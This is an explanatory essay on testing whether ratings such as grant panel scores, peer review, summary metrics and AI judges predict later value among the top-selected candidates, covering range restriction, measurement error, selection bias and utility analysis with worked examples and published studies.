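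Even the better method could not show which of the three scores was best at the very top. In the top 10%, or 321 molecules, the worst score was clearly behind. In the top 1%, or 32 molecules, no difference was significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, and the top 0.1% held only three molecules. BEDROC, a popular summary measure that gives extra weight to early finds, was 0.74 for the combined score and 0.69 for the best single program. Ash and Hughes-Oliver trace that advantage mostly to molecules near the 10% mark, well beyond what a laboratory would normally test.

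An interval for one cut-off is valid only if the tester chose that cut-off in advance. Someone who picks the best point after seeing the whole curve needs a confidence band, which is wide enough to contain the entire true curve in 95% of studies. Ash and Hughes-Oliver simulate how the errors at different cut-offs move together, and find the smallest multiple of the standard error that keeps the whole curve inside the band. They first add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the counts, because the band would otherwise be too narrow when few candidates have been tested. In simulations with 150,000 molecules, these bands had good coverage without being needlessly wide.

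Brocidiacono and colleagues recommend reporting the lower end of the interval as a main result. One program's best enrichment on a single protein was 50, but the interval ran from 3.5 to 100, so the result supported a claim of little more than 3.5. For the funder's 12 good grants out of 50, the estimated enrichment is 4.8 and the lower limit is about 2.9. The lower limit is also safer than the estimate for deciding how much money to allocate by rating.

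### When later value is measured badly

So far the funder has measured later value perfectly. Real measures of research quality contain a good deal of error. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that reflects real differences between candidates, and it reduces a correlation by a known factor:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If reliability is 0.5 among the funded proposals, the observed tail correlation falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, and the number of outcomes needed rises from 176 to about 355.

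Reliability is lower in the tail than in the whole pool because the real differences between candidates are smaller there, with the same amount of measurement error. For example, a reliability of 0.56 across the whole pool corresponds to 0.50 among the 50 funded proposals.

*Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes the same effect in job performance ratings, and warns that using a reliability estimate from a narrowed group to correct a correlation for the full group will overcorrect it.

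Dividing the measured correlation by √reliability estimates the true correlation, but it widens the interval by the same factor, so the funder learns nothing more about whether the relation exists. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* points out that the interval should be wider still, because the reliability is itself an estimate. Averaging two independent assessors' scores for each outcome does help, because it raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.67 and reduces the number of grants needed from 355 to about 265. This takes about 530 assessments instead of 355, which is worthwhile when grants are scarcer than assessors.

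*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) shows that a large collection of outcomes can carry little information. An online platform wanted a fast metric to stand in for profit when it tested changes on its customers. It had 69 candidate metrics and 262 past experiments, each comparing customers who got a change with customers who didn't. For a good metric, the effects of the changes on the metric would match their effects on profit across experiments. But profit was so noisy that the reliability of its measured effects was only 0.104.

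The experiments were also very unequal. A few with unusually large effects on a metric largely determined the line relating that metric to profit. Provenzano measures this with an effective number of experiments:

effective number = (Σd²)² / Σd⁴

where d is the distance of each experiment's effect on the metric from the average effect. If all the distances are equal, the result is the actual number of experiments, and if one dwarfs the others, it is close to 1. For the median metric it was ten. Normally distributed effects would have given about 87, a third of 262, so the shortfall is large but smaller than it first appears. One of the same two experiments was the most influential for 61 of the 69 metrics. A funder can apply this formula to its winners' ratings before any outcomes arrive, and for 50 grants from the top of a normal curve it gives around ten.

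### Errors that the rating and the outcome share

Random error in later value hides a real relation between the rating and later value, but an error that affects both can create a false one. In an experiment, for example, the customers who get the change may by chance include more big spenders, which makes both the fast metric and profit look better even if the change did nothing. In grant review, a specialist who scores a proposal and later judges its results may be generous both times because they like the topic.

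Provenzano measured this effect. The test ranked the metrics on half of the experiments, then used each metric to decide which changes to approve in the other half. A metric's payoff was the average effect on profit of the changes approved using it, and a ranking method's score was the rank correlation between its ranking and those payoffs. The simplest ranking method scored 0.249 when decisions and payoffs were based on data from different customers, and 0.562 when they were based on data from the same customers.

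A simulation in which no change had any real effect confirmed the cause. The median metric still appeared to raise profit by 0.83 standard errors when the metric and profit were measured on the same customers, but the apparent gain was practically zero when they were measured on separate customers. A grant funder can guard against this error by having different people judge the proposals and the results.

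On this platform, subtracting the shared error when ranking the metrics made the ranking worse. Metrics closely tied to profit across individual customers had more shared error, and also tended to track profit better across experiments. In a simple example from Provenzano, metric A has a true covariance with profit of 1.0 and a shared error of 1.0, while metric B has 0.8 and 0.4. (Covariance is correlation before division by the standard deviations.) The observed totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the exact shared error reduces the gap to 0.2, but the noise from having few experiments is as large as before, so telling the two metrics apart takes 16 times as many experiments.

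In simulations based on the platform's data, the simplest method put 82% of pairs of metrics in the right order, compared with 64% for a method that removed all the shared error. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated world, the simplest method fell to 60%. These results come from one platform with a very noisy outcome, and removing the shared error when ranking metrics could help elsewhere. It still needs to be kept out of the final evaluation, where it inflates the score whichever ranking method is used.

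### Why the best of many ratings looks too good

A funder may try several ratings, such as different panels, scoring rules or AI judges, and keep the one that does best on past grants. The best rating's result will usually be too high because it is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 ratings all have a true tail correlation of 0.21 and the funder tests each on 50 grants. If their errors are independent, the best will show a correlation of about 0.45. If all 20 have a true correlation of zero, the best will still show about 0.27.

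In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) studies this effect when every candidate estimate is unbiased on its own. With many independent candidates, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by roughly √(2 ln L) standard errors, where L is the number tried. Ratings tested on the same grants share some of their chance error, which makes the excess smaller. The excess depends on how many clearly different ratings the funder tried, so 20 slight variations on one scoring rule inflate the highest estimate much less than 20 unrelated rules do.

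Repeating the whole search doesn't expose the problem. In one of Biau's examples, 2,981 candidates each have a true value of zero and a standard error of 0.10. The highest estimate averages 0.35 and varies by only about 0.03 between repetitions. Two teams that ran the same search on separate data would report nearly the same wrong number, though they would almost never pick the same candidate.

New outcomes remove the bias, because the luck that made a rating look best doesn't carry over to them. The funder can choose a rating on one round of grants and measure how well it does on the next. If the funder then uses the second round to choose again, those outcomes are no longer new, and it needs a third round to measure the new choice.

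## Reading a weak result among the top candidates

Suppose the funder in the grant example tests its rating on a new round and finds a correlation of 0.05 among the 50 winners, compared with 0.5 across the pool. A sound rating would produce a correlation this low about 13% of the time, and there are other possible explanations, so this result alone doesn't show that panels can't tell good proposals from excellent ones. Researchers have argued over similar results for text metrics, medical grants and conference papers, often after comparing the tail correlation with the wrong number.

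### How to diagnose a weak tail correlation

The funder should start by comparing 0.05 with 0.21, the correlation that range narrowing alone would produce. With 50 grants, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from −0.23 to 0.32, so the result is consistent with both a sound rating and a useless one. Only a correlation below about −0.07 would be significantly lower than 0.21. With 200 grants, that threshold rises to about 0.07. The 0.21 is also uncertain, because it is calculated from an estimate of the overall correlation. If the funder estimated an overall correlation of 0.5 from 200 randomly sampled outcomes, its 95% interval would run from 0.39 to 0.60, and the predicted tail correlation would be between 0.16 and 0.27.

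If the funder has outcomes from further down the ranking, it can compare the top with other narrow bands. The bands should cover equally wide ranges of ratings rather than hold equal numbers of candidates. The middle third of the 1,000 proposals has ratings within 0.43 standard deviations of average, while the top third runs from 0.43 to about 3 above it. Even a sound rating therefore has a correlation of 0.14 in the middle third and 0.29 in the top third, so it looks twice as good at the top. Cutting the pool at one standard deviation below and above average gives fairer bands, with correlations of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25 from bottom to top.

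However, a top band that wide contains 159 proposals, so a fault confined to the top 50 can be hard to see in it. If ratings predicted nothing within those 50, the correlation in the band would fall only from 0.25 to about 0.20. It is better to compare the 50 winners with a middle band whose ratings have the same standard deviation, 0.37. That band runs from 0.66 below average to 0.66 above and contains about 490 proposals. A sound rating has a correlation of 0.21 in both groups. If the correlation in the middle band is also below 0.21, the problem isn't specific to the top.

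The funder should also look at the slope, which is the rise in later value per standard deviation of rating. Narrowing the range of ratings leaves the slope at 0.5. A correlation of 0.05 among the 50 winners corresponds to a slope of about 0.12, with an interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The slope is therefore no easier to measure than the correlation, but the funder can compare it directly with the slope in the rest of the pool. The slope also distinguishes a flat relation, which lowers both the slope and the correlation, from wider scatter, which lowers only the correlation.

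With enough outcomes, the situations described in earlier sections would look like this:

| Situation | Correlation, middle band | Correlation, 50 winners | Slope, 50 winners | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rating | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 20 hopeless proposals raise the overall correlation | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Outcomes scatter twice as widely among the winners | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
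| Ratings predict nothing among the winners | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Panels badly overrate ten average proposals | 0.21 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.86 |

The ten overrated proposals are easier to spot in the tail correlation than in the selection gain, because the correlation turns negative when the highest-rated winners do worst. Selecting on criteria besides the rating can also make it negative. A funder that has ruled this out should look at its highest-rated grants one by one.

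### The dispute over summary metrics

Researchers who study automatic text summaries disagreed about whether metrics failed specifically among the best summaries or within any narrow range of quality. ROUGE, the standard metric for nearly 20 years, counts the words or phrases that a computer's summary shares with a human-written one. Researchers had tested ROUGE and its rivals on summaries from old contests, and most of these were worse than what newer systems wrote. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) found that metrics which behaved alike on average-scoring summaries gave strongly conflicting results on high-scoring ones. Peyrard called for researchers to collect human judgements of high-scoring summaries, because without them nobody could tell which metric to trust.

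In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with six metrics and hundreds of summaries of each document. Peyrard had compared the top summaries with the full set, so the range narrowed as the scores rose. Bhandari and colleagues instead divided the range of scores into three bands of equal width. The table gives Kendall's tau for some pairs of metrics. BERTScore and MoverScore use language models to compare meanings.

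| Pair of metrics | Texts | All summaries | Low band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, MoverScore | 2008–2009 contests | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 | 2008–2009 contests | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore, ROUGE-1 | CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| MoverScore, ROUGE-1 | CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

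The metrics disagreed in every band, and Bhandari and colleagues concluded that the width of the band mattered more than its position. Their figures fully support this for the contest summaries, where none of the 15 pairs of metrics agreed least in the top band. For the news summaries, eight of the 15 pairs agreed least in the top band, so a high score may have made some difference. But narrowing the range usually affected agreement much more than moving from one band to another.

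Bhandari and colleagues sorted summaries by their average score across all the metrics. Within a narrow band of averages, a summary that scores high on one metric tends to score lower on others, just as test scores and grades offset each other among admitted students. This lowers the agreement between metrics in every band. The researchers also left out correlations that weren't statistically significant, which raises the average correlations.

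Agreement between metrics doesn't show whether any of them agrees with people. For *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues collected the human judgements that Peyrard had asked for. They took 100 news articles, each summarized by 25 systems, and paid people to check which facts from a reference summary each system's summary contained. Then they compared the metrics' scores with the human judgements across all the systems, and again across only the best k systems, for smaller and smaller k.

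Among systems that wrote summaries in their own words, ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, agreed well with people at every k. Among systems that copied whole sentences from the article, several metrics agreed better with people as k fell. When the researchers mixed the two types of system, agreement weakened, and some correlations turned negative for small k. The small groups had too few systems for significance tests. The researchers also chose the top systems by human score, so their test could leave out systems that a metric badly overrated.

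Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested how well ROUGE ranks systems with similar scores, which are the ones developers usually compare. In a survey of recent papers, new systems beat older ones by an average of only 0.5 ROUGE points, so they looked at pairs no further apart than that. Among 16 systems, ROUGE's tau with human judgement was 0.45 across all pairs but 0.08 across these close pairs. In a second set, of 25 systems, it fell from 0.73 to zero. They concluded that ROUGE is barely better than chance in realistic comparisons.

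A developer should take that conclusion seriously, but it doesn't mean that ROUGE works worse on good systems. In the set of 16 systems, the close pairs made up a fifth of all pairs. For normally distributed quantities, a tau of 0.45 across all pairs implies a tau of about 0.09 across the closest fifth, which is almost exactly what Deutsch and colleagues found. BERTScore did better than this calculation predicts, with a tau of 0.42 instead of 0.26, although that result is based on only 24 pairs. These systems and metrics are now dated, but the same calculation works for any rating that has to separate closely matched candidates.

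### NIH grants: a tiny r² and a real slope

At NIH, a proposal's percentile score gives its place in the ranking, so lower is better. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008 with scores of 20 or better. They measured each grant's later value by counting the citations received by 2013 for papers it produced in its first five years.

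Scores accounted for less than 1% of the variance in citations (r² = 0.0078). The correlation was about 0.09, with better scores going with more citations. The AUC for telling the more cited half of the grants from the less cited half was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% had no citations. Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers can recognise strong applications but can't predict which of them will be most productive, and suggested that NIH might choose among the top 20% by lottery.

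The slope makes the relationship look stronger than the r² does. Each extra percentile point (a slightly worse score) went with 9.6 fewer citations, with a standard error of 0.34. Between the 1st and 20th percentiles, that adds up to about 180 citations, more than the median grant's 128. The r² is tiny because citations varied widely among grants with the same score, with a standard deviation of about 600. The scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, which corresponds to 54 citations, and dividing 54 by roughly 600 gives the correlation of 0.09.

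The slope matters more to a funder choosing whom to fund. If NIH had funded only the better-scored half of these grants, the average would have risen by about 48 citations per grant, roughly a sixth of the average of 291 for all funded grants in the original dataset. The scores would be a poor basis for telling any one applicant how their project will turn out.

Fang and colleagues also compared the average citations at each percentile. Grants scoring 2 or better did significantly better than all those with poorer scores, but no percentile from 3 onwards did. Each percentile contains about 5,000 grants, so the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations, which is larger than the 9.6 expected from the slope. The test is therefore weak, and would miss most differences between neighbouring percentiles even if the slope were the same at every score.

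The correlation here isn't low mainly because of a few heavily cited grants, although such grants can weaken a correlation. The AUC uses citations only to place each grant in the upper or lower half, so extreme counts don't affect it. For normally distributed quantities, an AUC of 0.54 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, which is also low.

Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.09 in the best-scored fifth corresponds to about 0.19 in the whole pool. The rating would then be weak everywhere, rather than working well lower down and failing at the top. No one can check this directly, because the rejected projects have no comparable outcomes.

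#### The contrary reading

Fang and colleagues took their data from an earlier analysis with nearly the opposite conclusion. That analysis covered 137,215 funded grants, including those with scores worse than 20. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, had 19% fewer citations. The relation was steepest among the best scores. Grants with scores near zero produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile. Because such papers are so rare, this difference was enough to double the average number per grant.

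The two analyses differ more on the question than on the facts. The earlier authors asked whether better-scored grants do better on average, and they do. But the score hardly separates individual good grants from bad ones, which is what Fang and colleagues examined.

Award year could have created part of the relation. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. Funding also became more competitive, so recent grants tended to have better scores. They could therefore have had both better scores and more citations even if reviewers had no foresight. On the other hand, older grants had more time to collect citations.

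Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for award year, but the earlier paper did. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse went with 19.6% fewer citations, a slightly larger difference than before the adjustment. For the number of papers, the difference shrank from 14.6% to 8.8%, so year and field explained part of that relation. After further adjustment for the applicant's publications, past grants and institution, the difference in citations was 14.8%. These percentages come from the whole range of funded grants, so they don't give the adjusted slope within the top 20 percentiles. But the earlier paper's plots, which also adjust for year, are steepest at the best scores, so award year probably explains little of the slope in citations.

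#### Grants funded out of order

In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the agency's peer review, argue that no study of funded grants can properly test the scores. They analysed 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded about 95% of applications in the top 10 percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th, and 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone. NIH's institutes chose these because they judged them better than their scores suggested, and often negotiated changes to the project before funding it, but the original score stayed on the record.

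If the institutes chose and improved these projects well, the worse-scored grants in the data are unusually good for their scores, which makes the slope too flat. The earlier analysis offers some support for this, because citations rose as scores got worse among the 1% of grants with scores worse than 50. Fang and colleagues describe an opposite effect. Exceptions tend to receive their money late and with a reduced budget, which could harm their results and make the slope too steep. Neither team measured which effect was larger. Keeping only scores of 20 or better removes the most unusual exceptions, but not those just below the cut-off.

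Lindner and Nakamura also recall a test for selecting trainee pilots. Its correlation with completing the training was 0.64 among all candidates but only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. They attribute the drop to range narrowing, but the formula predicts that narrowing would lower the correlation only to about 0.34. The formula is only a rough guide when the outcome is pass or fail, and the top group may have been small. Still, narrowing alone doesn't fully explain the low figure, and readers can notice this only by calculating the prediction.

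### NeurIPS papers: too little evidence to call reviewers blind

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 programme of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. For *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they looked up how often other researchers had cited that year's papers. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying the good ones.

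The conference accepted about 25% of submissions. If the correlation across all submissions had been 0.2, range narrowing would have reduced it to about 0.10 among the accepted papers. The 95% interval around the observed correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so the result is compatible with an overall correlation of 0.2, or even one as high as about 0.29. It rules out an overall correlation of 0.5, which would have shrunk only to 0.27.

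Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Among these, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. Rejected papers have a wider range of scores than accepted ones, so the gap between 0.22 and the accepted papers' 0.05 exaggerates any advantage reviewers have in judging weak papers. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation among the lowest 75% is about one and a half times that among the top 25%. If the slope is also the same in both groups, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers implies about 0.15 among the accepted ones.

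The observed 0.05 is about 1.8 standard errors below that prediction, after allowing for uncertainty in both figures. This is some evidence that the relation flattens at the top, but the difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The traced papers may also differ from the 584 that the chairs couldn't find, many of which their authors probably abandoned.

Combining the accepted and rejected papers gives a stronger correlation, but acceptance itself probably brought papers earlier publication and more readers. Some of the difference in citations between the two groups would then be an effect of the decision, not evidence that it was right. Cortes and Lawrence therefore analysed the groups separately. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

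Among the accepted papers, other scores from the same reviewers correlated more strongly with citations than the quality score did. The correlation was 0.16 for their yes-or-no judgement of a paper's potential impact and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clearly written papers may both make reviewers confident and attract citations. The comparison understates the quality score a little, because the conference selected mainly on quality and so narrowed that score's range most. Correcting for this raises its correlation from 0.05 to about 0.10, still well below 0.25.

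Larger samples from later years suggest that quality scores do carry some information among accepted papers. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) correlated review scores with the logarithm of citations per month, excluding uncited papers.

| Conference | Accepted papers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 2,285 | 0.085 |
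| NeurIPS 2022 | 2,553 | 0.085 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 2,963 | 0.103 |
| ICLR 2021 | 837 | 0.163 |
| ICLR 2022 | 1,072 | 0.175 |
| ICLR 2023 | 1,507 | 0.168 |

The NeurIPS correlations, which Hoepner and colleagues call negligible, are each at least four standard errors above zero and close to the 0.10 predicted from an overall correlation of 0.2. They are also within about one standard error of the 2014 result, which came from a sample too small to detect a relation of this size. At ICLR, another machine-learning conference, the correlations were somewhat higher. Papers in popular fields attract more citations whatever their quality, and when the researchers split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

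### Research ideas: when one source gets higher marks

A rating can also rank candidates fairly well within each source while favouring one source over another. In an earlier study, expert reviewers gave research ideas from an AI system higher marks than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the AI ideas led to better research (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025). They randomly gave each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. Each researcher carried out the project, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

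| Average score, 1–10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead and finished slightly behind, although the final differences weren't significant when the researchers counted each project once. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers assigned ideas at random rather than choosing those with high scores.

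Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results and the quality of the experiments. In six projects, all with AI ideas, researchers also replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the results don't show how good current AI ideas are.

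Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. With so few projects, the intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.3 and from −0.3 to 0.6, so neither correlation shows that the original scores were useless within a source. The evidence that the original scores favoured one source is much stronger.

This kind of bias distorts the make-up of the top group most. Suppose half of the funder's 1,000 proposals come from a source that panels overrate by one standard deviation, and that the two sources are equally good. Then about 45 of the 50 grants go to the overrated source. The overall correlation falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, and the tail correlation is still about 0.21, so the funder would not notice the bias from either figure. The selection gain falls from 1.03 to 0.94. If the overrated source is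 instead half a standard deviation worse than the other, the gain falls to about 0.7.

To detect the bias, the funder must compare proposals from different sources that received similar ratings. If one source's proposals regularly turn out worse than the other's at the same rating, panels are overrating that source's proposals. The sources here are AI systems and people, but they could also be universities, fields, or well-known and unknown applicants. The funder should choose which sources to compare before it sees the outcomes.

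### A score that still predicts inside the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project, identified children who had exceptional scores by age 13 on the SAT, a university admissions test, and followed them into adulthood. Because the researchers selected people by early score and tracked them whatever they went on to achieve, the study avoids the main problem with samples of successful adults.

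Researchers followed 1,586 people in the top 1% for their age over more than 25 years. Those with higher mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was true at each degree level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), so differences in education don't fully explain it. In an earlier comparison of 37 educational outcomes over ten years, the top quarter of the top 1% did better than the bottom quarter on more than 90% of them.

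These results are compatible with a weak correlation in the upper tail. If early score and later achievement were normally distributed with an overall correlation of 0.5, their correlation within the top 1% of early scorers would be only 0.18. But about 19% of the top quarter of that group would reach a level of achievement that 1% of the whole population reaches, compared with about 9% of the bottom quarter. A small correlation can therefore accompany a twofold difference in the chance of an exceptional outcome, and a large sample followed for decades can detect that difference.

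The pattern may continue at higher scores. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center reports that, of 259 people who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age, 37% went on to earn doctorates. In all these groups, the score may have caused some of the advantage as well as predicted it, because a very high score brings attention and opportunities.

The choice of test helped the researchers make such fine distinctions. The SAT is meant for students about to enter university, so even very able 12-year-olds rarely reach the maximum. On a test designed for their own age, many of them would have received full or nearly full marks, and the researchers couldn't have told the top 1% from the top 0.01%. A funder whose best proposals all receive the top mark has the same problem. It needs a scale that lets panels separate those proposals before it can learn whether the panels' judgements predict anything at the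 top.

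## How much allocation weight a rating has earned

A funder that has tested its rating at the top still has to decide how much allocation weight to give it, meaning how far the rating determines who gets money, from not at all to completely. No correlation counts as good enough in every case. A rating with a correlation of 0.2 can be well worth using, and even a perfect one can be a waste of money, depending on how many candidates the funder can choose, what good ones are worth, what the rating costs and how the funder would choose without it.

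Zeidner and Johnson (1989), in *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs*, trace how psychologists came to take these quantities into account. By the older measures of prediction error, a test needed a correlation of about 0.86 to halve the error. Clark Hull, who proposed one of these measures in the 1920s, noted in a footnote that an employer can raise its recruits' average performance by setting a high cut-off. Taylor and Russell followed this up in 1939 with tables that give the share of successes among those selected for any combination of correlation, selection fraction and share of good applicants.

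The tables treat all successes as equal. In the 1940s Hubert Brogden replaced success and failure with graded performance, valued it in money and subtracted the cost of testing. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later set this approach, which psychologists call utility analysis, within decision theory, where a test is judged by the payoff from the decisions made with it. Brogden observed in 1949 that his colleagues seemed to accept tests with correlations of 0.3 or more, although a test would have needed at least 0.6 by the older error measure. Neither threshold reflects the value of the selection.

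### When graded value repays the cost of rating

The selection gain gives the average improvement per grant in standard deviations of later value. Multiplying it by the money value of one standard deviation, and then by the number of grants, gives the total benefit. The rating is worth using if

number chosen × spread of later value × selection gain > cost of the rating

Suppose one standard deviation of later value is worth £50,000 and reviewing costs £1,000 per proposal, or £1 million for all 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the benefit over a lottery is 50 × £50,000 × 1.03, or about £2.6 million. The benefit exceeds the cost of reviewing at any correlation above about 0.19.

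If the funder had only five grants to give, even a perfect rating would yield a benefit of only £720,000, and a lottery would be better. With 500 grants, a correlation of 0.05 would be enough. Stricter selection raises the gain per grant but spreads the cost of reviewing over fewer grants.

The money value of one standard deviation is the hardest input to estimate. Zeidner and Johnson describe break-even analysis, which instead calculates how large that value must be for the gain to cover the cost. Here it is £1 million divided by 50 × 1.03, or about £19,400. The funder only has to judge whether a proposal one standard deviation above average is worth at least that much more than an average one. Zeidner and Johnson add that the gains reported in earlier studies were so large that break-even figures alone would almost certainly have led to the same decisions.

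Those reported gains were not always reliable. In the 1980s the US Department of Labor promoted a plan for the public employment service to refer job seekers to employers in order of their aptitude test scores. The psychologist John Hunter estimated that the plan would have been worth about $80 billion to employers for the workers placed in 1980. In the National Academies' *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, an expert committee used the same formula with different inputs.

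| Input | Hunter | Committee, higher estimate | Committee, lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in correlation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spread of output, as a share of wages | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean standardised score of those hired | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Gain, as a share of wages | 35% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Total gain | $80 billion | About $10 billion | $1.5 billion |

The committee lowered the first input partly because Hunter had compared the test with random hiring. Employers already had ways of choosing, so only the test's improvement over those methods counts. When a funder adds a new rating to an old one, the improvement may also be smaller than it seems. If the old method has a correlation of 0.1 with later value, the new one has a correlation of 0.3, and the two are unrelated, their combined correlation is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, rather than the sum, 0.4.

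Changing the third input reduced the estimate most. Hunter assumed that employers would hire the top tenth of applicants, which implies that the other nine-tenths would never work. Most of them find jobs elsewhere, so one employer's gain is partly another's loss. A national research funder has a similar problem if other funders support the proposals it rejects. The committee considered even its own figures highly speculative and advised officials to stop publishing dollar estimates.

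A rating that is better than chance can still do harm if it replaces a more accurate method. Lee and colleagues tested selectors inside three AI agents that write machine-learning programs and keep the best one. Two of the agents normally ran each candidate program to measure its performance. When the researchers replaced those runs with a fast selector that picked the better program in about 56% of pairs, one agent's mean score fell from 0.600 to 0.499 and the other's from 0.616 to 0.484. With a selector that picked correctly in about 79% of pairs, both scores stayed within 0.01 of the original, and the work took less than a quarter of the time. These figures come from one run on each of ten tasks, so they are rough.

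### When only success counts

For some funders a project either succeeds or is worth nothing. If a success brings a benefit B and a grant costs C, funding a proposal with a chance p of success returns pB on average. The funder comes out ahead if pB is greater than C:

precision needed = cost of a grant / benefit of a success

If a grant costs £100,000 and a success is worth £500,000, the funder needs a precision above 20% to make a profit. The rating's precision is 24.4%, so awards based on it return £1.22 for each pound spent on grants, compared with 25p for a lottery with a precision of 5%. The funder can ignore the cost of reviews when deciding whether to make the awards, because it has already paid for them, but it should count that cost when deciding whether to run the scheme again. At £1,000 per proposal, reviews add £20,000 to the cost of each grant and raise the required precision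 to 24%, leaving almost no profit.

The two rules can disagree. Lee and colleagues describe a choice between a program that always scores 0.60 and one that has a 51% chance of scoring 0.61 but otherwise scores 0. The second is more likely to score higher, but its average score is about half that of the first. A funder should use the success rule only if results beyond the standard for success don't matter.

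Taylor and Russell's tables can also give the correlation at which a round of grants breaks even. In the table below, 5% of proposals are capable of success.

| Share of proposals funded | Correlation needed if a success is worth 5 grants | Correlation needed if a success is worth 10 grants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 30% | Impossible | 0.37 |

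A correlation of 0.5 is therefore enough with 50 grants but not quite with 100, where precision drops to 19%. With 300 grants, even a perfect rating would not be enough, because only 50 of the 1,000 proposals can succeed.

The table assumes that the relation between rating and later value has the same form all the way up. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) shows how much this matters with two invented sets of 1,000 test-takers. In both sets, test score and job performance correlate at 0.65. In the first, everyone in the top four of ten score bands succeeds. In the second, performance varies widely among high scorers and many fail. An employer for whom failures are expensive could rely on the first test but not the second.

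Allred recommends an expectancy chart, which gives the success rate for each band of scores. The chart can also help a funder decide where to stop funding proposals. The 24.4% is an average over 50 grants, but each grant has to earn back its own cost, which in the example takes a 20% chance of success. The chance falls to 20% at around the 33rd proposal and to about 17% by the 50th. Stopping at the 33rd would raise the funder's expected profit from about 11 times the cost of a grant to about 12. A funder that has to spend its whole budget can't stop early. Its alternative to the 50th proposal is the 51st, so only the order of the proposals matters.

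### Why published thresholds don't transfer

Developers who use AI judges also want a fixed standard, and Landesberg offers one for picking the best of four answers. A judge with a within-prompt correlation of about 0.17 should recover 25% of the possible gain, one with 0.42 should recover 50%, and one with 0.76 should recover 75%. Landesberg suggests selection becomes useful in practice at about 0.4.

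The study's own results don't follow these thresholds closely:

| Test | Candidates per prompt | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 5,000 prompts | 4 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| Several answers from one model, 24 prompts | 4 | 0.29 | 2.2% |
| Mathematics problems, 512 prompts | 4 | 0.30 | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, 300 prompts | 2 | 0.62 | 49.5% |
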